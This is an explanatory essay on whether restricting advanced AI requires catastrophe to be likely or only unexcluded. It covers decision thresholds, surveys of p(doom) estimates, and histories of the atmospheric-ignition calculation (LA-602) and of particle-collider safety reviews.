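# Restricting AI development: must catastrophe be likely, or is it enough that no one can rule it out?

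## Two different reasons to restrict a dangerous technology

Some people want governments to restrict the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they believe it will probably cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others do not predict a catastrophe but point out that nobody has shown the chance of one to be acceptably small, and they think developers should wait until somebody has. The question is whether the second reason is enough, or whether a catastrophe has to be likely before a society may restrict the technology.

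Both reasons often lead to the same demand, such as a ban on building superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at essentially all mental tasks). The difference matters when people disagree about the odds of catastrophe. Someone who puts them at 2%, or who refuses to name a figure, cannot call for a ban on the ground that catastrophe is likely, but may still have a case on the ground that no one can rule it out. The issue predates AI. Physicists tried to rule out by calculation that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and later that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, before they went ahead with either.

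### The two arguments

The high-probability argument goes like this:

1. If developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, a catastrophe will probably follow.
2. Nobody should be free to do something that will probably cause a catastrophe.
3. So governments should stop developers from building superintelligence with present methods.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, came close to the opening premise in September 2026, the month he joined the company's board. In a statement in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he said he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone built it without more robust alignment (methods for making an AI's goals match what people want), and that most people could then die.

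The missing-bound argument has a different shape:

1. Nobody should be free to do something that might cause a catastrophe unless someone has shown, by a conservative argument, that the probability of catastrophe is below an acceptable level.
2. No one has shown this for superintelligence.
3. So governments should stop developers from building superintelligence until someone does.

A conservative argument assumes the more dangerous answer wherever there is doubt and still concludes that the risk is acceptable. For example, an engineer who does not know how many people will crowd onto a footbridge assumes that it is full and everyone is jumping, then checks that it would hold.

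Hardly anyone thinks that people should be free to do what will probably end in catastrophe, so the high-probability argument depends on its factual claim about AI. The factual claim in the missing-bound argument is much easier to accept, because even someone who expects superintelligence to go well can admit that they can't prove it will. Such a person will object instead to the argument's principle, which puts the burden of proof on developers and restricts them if they can't show that their work is safe. If supporters of restriction had to prove danger instead, the same ignorance would leave developers free to build.

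If catastrophe is likely, no sound argument can show that it is very unlikely. A pessimist, who thinks catastrophe very likely if developers build superintelligence with present methods, can therefore use both arguments. But a moderate, who takes the risk seriously but gives it a much lower or less certain probability, can accept that a safety argument is missing without accepting that catastrophe is likely.

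Published work often mixes the two arguments. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) starts from the judgement that developing smarter-than-human AI is extremely dangerous. Yet it proposes a moratorium, which might last for decades, that would end only when robust technical solutions ensure that powerful AI will not cause catastrophe. Ending it would therefore require ruling catastrophe out, which is the standard set by the second argument. Mowshowitz (2025), an AI blogger, argued more directly, in defence of a public statement against superintelligence, that society should not let anyone build it before they make "a strong case" that doing so is wise, or at least not insane.

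The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a related argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. Chappell gives superintelligence at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, adds that nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive its arrival, and concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. The 1% covers only the arrival of the technology, and the argument does not need a probability for what happens afterwards. The conclusion is much weaker than a call for a ban, because Chappell does not specify the precautions, and a reader could accept every premise and ask only for more safety research.

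### Ceilings, best guesses and floors

A safety bound is a maximum for the probability of a catastrophe, supported by an argument. A floor is a minimum supported in the same way, and an estimate is a best guess at the probability itself. All three can also apply to everyday risks, such as a car not starting tomorrow.

Suppose a car has started on each of the last 300 mornings. If its chance of failing on a given morning were 1% or more, 300 good starts in a row would happen less than one time in twenty (0.99^300 is about 0.049). The owner can therefore be reasonably confident of a ceiling of 1% on the chance of failure. A mechanic who knows the model and the age of the battery may estimate the chance at 1 in 5,000, which is far below the ceiling and consistent with it. To set a floor, the owner would need to have seen some failures. If the car had failed to start on 12 of the 300 mornings,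 a true failure rate of 2% or less would be hard to believe, because at 2% only about one such run in fifty would have 12 or more failures.

Suppose instead that the owner bought the car two days ago and it has started both times. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 78%. The ceiling is high because the owner has almost no evidence, not because the car will probably break down, and it would be just as high for a car that could never fail. So the fact that no one has shown a risk to be small does not imply that the risk is large, and a person can truthfully assert the first without believing the second. Whether to rely on the car is a separate matter that depends on the errand. Two good starts are enough for a trip to the shops, but someone who has to drive a patient to hospital at four in the morning might book a taxi.

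The physicist Adrian Kent made the same distinction in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), a critique of collider safety reviews. Kent explained that the reviewers had derived ceilings from the absence of something they would have expected to see if the risk were larger. Such a ceiling does not show how far below it the true risk lies, and the true risk may be exactly zero. To test whether a ceiling is reassuring by itself, Kent proposed asking whether you would still go ahead if the true probability equaled the ceiling. If you would not, the ceiling alone is not enough, though it may still help in combination with other arguments.

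### When stopping pays

Kent's test presupposes some view of how large a risk is worth running. The usual way to get one is to compare expected costs. Let *c* be the cost of stopping an activity, *L* the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and *p* the probability that it does. Assume for the moment that stopping removes the whole risk. Whoever stops loses *c* for certain. Whoever goes ahead loses *L* with probability *p*, which is an expected loss of *pL*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

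*c* < *pL*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*L*.

The activity should not go ahead if the probability of catastrophe is above the threshold *c*/*L*. If giving up a technology were as bad as losing 8 million lives, and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000.

Assuming that stopping removes the whole risk favors restriction. Some countries may ignore a ban, or the ban may only postpone the danger. If stopping removes only a fraction *r* of the risk, it reduces the expected loss by *rpL*, and the threshold rises to *c*/(*rL*). In the example, the threshold doubles to 1 in 500 if a ban removes half the risk, and rises to 1 in 10 if it removes a hundredth. A ban may also create new dangers, which should be counted in *c*.

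People disagree about *c* and *L* as well as about *p*. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. In their baseline, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and, where nobody can bring it to zero, might prefer not to develop the technology at all. That result can reverse if they assume human wellbeing rises without limit as consumption rises. An enormous boom can then be worth risking extinction for, because forgoing it would mean giving up so much. In the terms used above, a larger *c* raises the threshold. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for measures that make AI safer.

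Mowshowitz argues that *c* is small for at least some opponents. Many of the loudest critics of the statement against superintelligence believe that nobody will build it in the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable ban would barely affect AI development during those years, and they would lose little by agreeing to it. The argument holds only if regulators can distinguish work that leads to superintelligence from other work on AI.

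If the threshold is anywhere near 1 in 1,000, catastrophe does not have to be likely to justify restriction. The high-probability argument therefore relies on a higher probability than is needed. A 2% chance is about 20 times the threshold, so a moderate who trusts that estimate can argue for restriction from it alone. The missing-bound argument is for people who have no estimate they trust, or who cannot get others to accept theirs. They still need a threshold, and hence some view of *c* and *L*, but not *p*.

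### One range of probabilities and four rules

Suppose the threshold is still 1 in 1,000, and careful people who have seen all the evidence defend probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 60%. Nobody can narrow that range, so the best available floor and ceiling are 1 in 10,000 and 60%. The threshold lies between them, so whether to restrict depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | Deciding figure | Result |
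|---|---|---|
| Permit only if someone has shown the risk to be below 1 in 1,000 | Ceiling of 60% | Restrict |
| Restrict only if someone has shown the risk to be above 1 in 1,000 | Floor of 1 in 10,000 | Permit |
| Restrict only if someone has shown catastrophe to be likelier than not | Floor of 1 in 10,000 | Permit |
| Restrict if the central estimate is above 1 in 1,000 | Depends on the weighting | Either |

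All four rules use the same evidence. One permits an activity only if someone has put an upper bound on its risk, which makes the missing-bound argument a policy. Another restricts an activity only once catastrophe is proven more likely than not. Some careful people think it is that likely, but they cannot prove it to the rest, so this rule permits the activity.

Using a central estimate as a compromise shifts the dispute to how much weight each adviser's estimate should get. Suppose six out of ten advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the other four put it at 60%. The median is 1 in 10,000, so a government that goes by the median would permit the technology. If it went by the average, which is 24%, it would restrict the technology. The average is very sensitive to the highest estimates here. A single adviser who says 60% would keep it above the threshold even if 599 others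 all said 1 in 10,000. Some people will see that as prudent, and others will see it as giving the most frightened adviser a veto.

### What people think the probability is

The range in the example is invented, but real estimates vary at least as widely. In the AI debate, the figure is usually called p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term was mostly insiders' shorthand until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. In a post quoted in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and put the chance of that within a decade at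 more than 10%. According to Axios, he also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That second remark is relevant to the missing-bound argument even for a reader who thinks 10% is far too high.

Other individuals' estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25% and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

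Surveys have not produced an agreed figure either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a government that restricted AI above a 10% risk would do so if it used the mean but not if it used the median. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers were much closer together, with a median of 10%. Those answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls, and are poor evidence about the risk itself.

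The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gives a 2% chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 10% chance. The columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI kills around a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

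These estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Hubinger meant everyone's death within ten years, the researchers' question also covered disempowerment, and the panel's figures depend on how fast AI advances. But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question. In the 2024 study *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%. If the threshold for restricting AI were a 1% chance of catastrophe, the two groups would give opposite advice.

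There is also no agreed method for deciding who is right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) observe that most risk figures are either based on a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or deduced from a trusted theory. Extinction by AI has no close precedents and no such theory, so estimates of its probability rest on subjective judgement. Hinton agrees that the numbers are unreliable, and told CNN that anybody who gives one is "really just making a wild guess".

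The missing-bound argument is attractive because its defenders do not have to win the dispute over p(doom), and every admission that nobody can calculate the figure helps them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the same admission as a reason against restriction. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burden falls unevenly, as it would on the people and companies who benefit from openly released AI models. On their view, whoever wants to restrict AI must justify doing so with more than a guess.

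## The atmospheric ignition calculation, 1942–1946

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, seem to have been the first to try to rule out a global catastrophe by calculation. At a meeting in Berkeley, California, in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller warned his colleagues that the bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the air that could spread through the whole atmosphere.

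An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller worried about fusion, in which light nuclei join and also release energy. Nuclei repel each other electrically, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at very high speed, which in a gas requires a very high temperature. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made the surrounding air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the energy released might heat the next layer of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, and so on around the world.

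Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, was worried enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was an authority on how very hot gases cool by radiation. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite.

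The analysis people usually cite is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret Los Alamos report written by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller in August 1946. They knew that much of the physics was uncertain, and they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". This makes their reasoning conservative, because if a nuclear fire could not spread through an atmosphere more flammable than ours, it could not spread through ours either.

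### Energy gained and energy lost

A nuclear fire can spread only if the reactions in the hot air release energy faster than the air loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates over a range of temperatures, which they gave in millions of electron volts (MeV). A temperature of 1 MeV is about 12 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times the temperature at the centre of the Sun.

They calculated the energy that fusion releases each second, per nitrogen nucleus, as

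½ *N* ⟨*σv*⟩ *Q*.

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, *σ* is the cross section (the target area that one nucleus presents to another for fusion), *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is the energy released by one reaction. The angle brackets mean an average over all speeds at a given temperature, and the factor of one half avoids counting each pair of nuclei twice.

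The density of air was known and the speeds of the nuclei follow from the temperature, but nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumes that any two nuclei that touch will react, which gives a cross section of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). One version of the calculation used this value at every speed, as if nuclei did not repel each other. The other reduced it for slower collisions, using the physicist George Gamow's formula for the chance that a nucleus gets through the repulsion by quantum tunnelling.

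They took *Q* to be 17.7 MeV, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). They treated every reaction as this one, though some real collisions would end in other ways and release less energy. With the constant cross section, the formula gives a gain of about 1.3 MeV per nucleus every microsecond at a temperature of 10 MeV.

They also checked other reactions. A bomb over the sea could fill the air with steam, and so with hydrogen, whose nuclei can react with nitrogen. But those reactions have a smaller cross section than nitrogen fusion, about 1 barn at most, and release less energy. The particles from nitrogen fusion could also react with fresh nitrogen. Some of these reactions, those involving neutrons and alpha particles, had been measured, and their cross sections peaked at around an eighth of a barn.

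The heated air also loses energy through radiation. At these temperatures electrons come loose from their atoms and give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them, a process called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. Hotter electrons radiate more. The calculation assumes that all the energy from fusion goes to the nuclei first and reaches the electrons only slowly. The electrons then stay much cooler than the nuclei and radiate less, which makes a fire easier to sustain.

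The authors called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". A fire dies out if this ratio is above 1, and they found it above 1 at every temperature. However, it fell steeply as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. They described this as disquieting, in a passage that Wiescher quotes in full in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. The 1.6 is a ratio of energies and does not translate into a probability. It means that at the worst temperature, and with inputs that already exaggerated the danger, fusion would have had to release 60% more energy to match the losses.

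### How much air a bomb would have to heat

Heating a small pocket of air to 10 MeV would not be enough, because fast particles would escape and carry their energy away. The alpha particles from nitrogen fusion can travel about 57 metres through air, so *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946) takes a sphere of that radius as the least that a bomb would have to heat. Heating it would take the energy from the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material. The paper estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this in practice, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes. The first atomic bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, Carr's 2021 history of its test.

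A different reaction, whose heavier products stop sooner, would need a sphere of only 7 metres, but it releases less energy, so its safety factor is higher. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" says that a hydrogen bomb, which Teller was already promoting, might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because it would waste less of its energy as radiation. Even so, the paper puts the volume of a sufficiently powerful bomb at more than 1,000 cubic metres.

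The figure of 1.6 leaves out another way that a sphere of air large enough to hold on to its particles would lose energy. X-rays leaving such a sphere are likely to hit hot electrons and carry off some of their energy, a process called inverse Compton scattering. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates that this would stop the burning before it had spread far compared with the depth of the atmosphere. It also finds that a very large fireball could not stay hot by trapping its own radiation, because filling that much space with radiation at such a temperature would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the reactions could supply.

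Other effects would probably have left less of the bomb's energy for the fire, but the authors were unsure of them, so their policy required leaving them out.

### What the authors left open

The abstract of LA-602 ends by calling a chain reaction in air impossible, but the report's conclusion is more guarded. It says only that it is "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread is less likely still. It leaves a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself. It adds that even a fire that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. LA-602 calls further work highly desirable because its argument is complex and has little experimental support.

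Exaggerating the inputs protects a calculation against wrong numbers, but not against an overlooked way for the air to burn. The authors had reservations about both, and later work addressed both.

Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory began measuring fusion between nitrogen nuclei in 1952, on an accelerator built for such work. Alexander Zucker, who ran the experiments, later recalled that nobody had told him directly why anyone wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measurements showed fusion was less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. Wiescher calls the original cross section of 2 barns a crude estimate, but most likely a reliable upper limit. The true value probably never exceeds 1 barn, and halving the cross section would double the smallest safety factor to about 3.2.

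Another mode of burning was harder to rule out, because no single number could be measured to settle it. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, some 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and the air did not ignite. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, worked out the conditions under which any nuclear detonation could spread through an atmosphere or an ocean. They concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its seas could meet those conditions. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as ours could burn, but only if ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

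The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later compared LA-602 favourably with physicists' safety review of a particle collider.

### What was known before the first test

LA-602 is dated thirteen months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, so it could not have cleared the way for the test, as popular accounts sometimes suggest. Earlier work must have reassured the physicists in 1945, and much less of that is available. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the question in 1943, which remains unpublished. In a 1991 interview, discussed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe told the journalist John Horgan that Konopinski's work at Los Alamos had settled the matter.

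David Hawkins's 1947 technical history of the laboratory gives some idea of the early calculation. The physicists had assumed the most energetic reaction and the largest cross sections that theory allowed, as in LA-602, and had found that losses were 60 times gains at a temperature of 3 MeV. Treating the electrons as being as hot as the nuclei gives a factor of about 60. In LA-602 the electrons are much cooler, so the margins are much smaller. The physicists may therefore have gone into the test with a less cautious calculation than the one they wrote up afterwards, although 3 MeV was still at least a hundred times hotter than they expected any bomb to get.

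The physicists had better evidence for how much energy the fireball would lose than for how much fusion would add. According to Wiescher, secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame confirmed Compton's estimates of the energy lost as radiation, but nobody had measured the fusion of nitrogen. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, in July, than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Although Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and had a motive for making it look safe by comparison, his admission is notable because he was the one who had raised the alarm.

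The test was held for military and diplomatic reasons unrelated to atmospheric ignition. Carr explains that few scientists trusted the complicated plutonium design enough to use it in combat untested, and that a dud over enemy territory could have handed the plutonium to the enemy. President Truman was also about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and officials wanted him to know whether the United States had a working bomb. On the question of ignition, the decision to test relied on theory and on the physicists' confidence in it.

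Some people could not put the idea of atmospheric ignition out of their minds. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts one scientist's complaint that the idea had got into a document that went to Washington, where somebody would notice it every so often and send the question back down. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the test, was so startled by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

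In March 1946, as the US Navy prepared to explode a bomb underwater, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe with an early version of the missing-bound argument. He complained that the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He admitted to knowing little nuclear physics and did not claim that the sea was likely to ignite. He was mainly afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless. At first, Bethe's public assurances did not express complete certainty. Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely".

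### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known figure, about three in a million, comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, and does not appear in LA-602. Buck had interviewed Compton, and she reported him as saying that he would not have gone ahead if calculation had proved the chance of vaporising the Earth to be greater than that. In her account, the calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project continued.

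It is hard to know how much of this to believe. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. But Compton lived until 1962 and is not known to have disputed the article. Kent counts this in the article's favor, since Compton would surely have wanted to correct a false report that he had gambled with the future of humanity.

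Bethe rejected the figure. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that the claim was nonsense and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible". This was much firmer than his Senate testimony, though by then he had thirty more years of evidence. In 2000 Kent asked him about the figure again through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

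Kent also looked for a possible source in LA-602 and found neither an estimate of the risk nor any result from which one could be derived. LA-602 makes a conservative argument by comparing the rates of energy production and loss, and it finds that the losses are greater even on its most dangerous assumptions. Getting a probability from this comparison would require the chance that one of those assumptions was not dangerous enough and the chance that the air could burn in a way the paper does not consider, and LA-602 estimates neither.

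The three-in-a-million figure is useless as a measure of the risk, but it may still indicate how much risk Compton was prepared to accept. AI Impacts found no other documented attempt by anyone on the project to set a limit. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Far more people might have died if Germany had got the bomb first, so the threshold was strict by the standards of the war. The physicist Max Tegmark has since named a proposed measure of AI risk the "Compton constant".

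But Compton's reported remarks imply two different rules. In the same article, he said that even "the slavery of the Nazis" was preferable to gambling with humanity's survival, which, taken literally, rules out any risk at all. The three-in-a-million rule, as Buck worded it, would have required stopping the project only if someone had proved that the danger exceeded the limit. If the calculation had been too uncertain to prove anything either way, the project would have stopped under the first rule but continued under the second.

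## How physicists bounded the risk from colliders, 1983–2008

The Manhattan Project's physicists had no earlier atomic explosions to study, so they had to calculate whether one would ignite the air. Particle colliders later raised a similar fear, but collisions like theirs happen in nature all the time, and physicists could count them.

A collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and collides them head-on. Most of the safety debate concerned two machines. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei and was about to start up in 1999. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, was nearly finished in mid-2008. It mostly collides protons, at a combined energy of up to 14 TeV (trillion electron volts), and sometimes lead nuclei.

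People worried about three kinds of disaster. One was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. A violent enough collision might then create a small bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Another worry was strangelets, small lumps of hypothetical "strange matter". Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, while strange matter would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Some theorists have speculated that it could be more stable than ordinary matter. A positively charged strangelet would collect electrons like any other nucleus and do no harm. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei and might turn them into more strange matter, and in theory this could continue until it had consumed the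 Earth.

Finally, a collision might pack enough energy into a small enough space to make a microscopic black hole, which might settle inside the Earth and slowly absorb it. In Einstein's theory of gravity, no collider comes close to the energy needed. But if space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might be powerful enough to make a black hole.

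There was no evidence that any of this could happen, but physics alone could not quite exclude all of it.

### Counting natural collisions

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Suppose that each collision of a given type has the same probability *p* of causing a disaster. The chance that *N* of them all pass harmlessly is

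(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*).

If *p* were 3/*N*, this chance would be e⁻³, or about 5%. So after *N* harmless collisions, an observer can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*N*. (The car that started 300 times in a row had a ceiling of 1% for the same reason.) Physicists usually drop the factor of 3 and say that *p* is at most of order 1/*N*. A collider that makes *n* collisions then carries a total risk of at most about

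*n*/*N*.

According to CERN's own safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a cosmic ray needs an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electron volts to match an LHC collision when it hits a stationary proton. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays strike each square centimetre of the Earth per second. Multiplying this rate by the Earth's surface area (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and its age (about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds) gives an *N* of more than 3 × 10²². Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two largest experiments over their planned life, so *n* is 2 × 10¹⁷. The Earth's survival therefore implies that the risk from the whole programme is at most about 1 in 150,000.

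The survival of a larger body puts a lower ceiling on the risk. The Sun has about 10,000 times the surface area of the Earth, so its survival lowers the ceiling to about 1 in a billion. Ellis and colleagues also include all the stars in the visible universe, and conclude that the equivalent of the LHC programme has already occurred naturally about 10³¹ times. Nobody has checked 10²² stars one by one, so this figure can only bound the risk of a disaster that astronomers would notice from Earth even if it happened to a single distant star.

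This method does not require a theory of what might go wrong, but it assumes that a disaster would have left an observable trace and that the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every relevant way.

Cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions in how fast their products move. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products keep moving forward at great speed, like the wreckage when a lorry hits a parked car. Two collider beams meet with equal and opposite momentum, so some of the products may be almost at rest. A dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray might fly through the Earth or break up on the way, while the same particle made in a collider might stay in the Earth.

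The difference hardly matters for vacuum decay, since a bubble would spread whatever its initial speed. Piet Hut and Martin Rees worked out this case in 1983, when RHIC was still a proposal. They counted collisions throughout our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. A bubble that started anywhere in it would already have reached us. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues report in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that Hut and Rees found about 10⁴⁷ collisions between heavy nuclei at energies comparable to RHIC's. RHIC expected to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so *n*/*N* is 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

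The 10⁴⁷ collisions are between iron nuclei. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are about 10¹⁰ times rarer. Counting only those collisions raises the ceiling to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still extremely small.

### The reviews for RHIC, 1999

The public debate started in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether RHIC might create black holes, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek dismissed black holes but added that strangelets were "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he thought a strangelet disaster implausible. The press took this up, as the legal scholar Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*. By the end of the month, Brookhaven's director had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

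Jaffe, Busza and their two colleagues dealt with black holes in a few lines. Even on very generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would have only 10⁻²² of the strength needed to make one. For vacuum decay they relied on Hut and Rees. They spent most of the report on strangelets, which would be dangerous only if four things were true:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Lumps small enough for a collider to make last long enough to do damage.
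- The stable form has a negative charge.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can actually produce such lumps.

Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely, especially the last. A strangelet would be cold and dense, and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. They also extrapolated from an experiment on how often particles in the debris stick together. Each extra proton or neutron in a lump cut the odds by a factor of about 50, and they assumed each strange quark cut them by another factor of 5. For a negatively charged strangelet as heavy as 20 protons, this comes to one in 10⁴⁶ collisions, or a chance of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's lifetime. They considered this a generous overestimate, but it assumes that a pattern seen in small nuclei also holds for strangelets, which nobody has ever observed.

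They also derived bounds from the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it, and which strange matter has evidently not consumed. They counted only one lunar collision in a million, because most strangelets made on the Moon would be moving fast and would break up in the soil. This was a larger discount than any of the four versions of their production model required. The bound depends on which collisions are assumed to be able to make a dangerous strangelet.

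| Collisions that could make a dangerous strangelet | Number on the Moon so far | Number counted | Ceiling on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

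Each ceiling is RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions divided by the number of collisions counted in that row. In the bottom row the two numbers are equal, so the ceiling is 100% and the Moon's survival puts no limit on the risk. The physical evidence is the same in every row. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the top row because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough to make them.

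Dar, De Rújula and Heinz took a more cautious approach in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), written at CERN. They assumed that only very heavy nuclei could make dangerous strangelets, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only nearly at rest relative to the collision as a whole. On these assumptions, every strangelet made on the Moon would be moving so fast that it would almost certainly shatter. To bound the risk, they therefore needed natural collisions that, like those in a collider, would produce slow strangelets.

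Dar and colleagues considered open space, where two cosmic rays of similar energy occasionally meet almost head-on. Any strangelets made there would be slow, would drift with the surrounding gas, and would end up in new stars when the gas collapsed. If *p* is the chance that one collision makes a strangelet, then by their estimate a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets. A strangelet that consumed its star would release more energy than an ordinary supernova. A galaxy with 25 billion stars, each about 10 billion years old, would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year in this way. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, and Dar and colleagues argued that they could not have overlooked another kind of supernova that was half as common. So *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹, which limits the risk from ten years of running RHIC to 2 in 100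 million.

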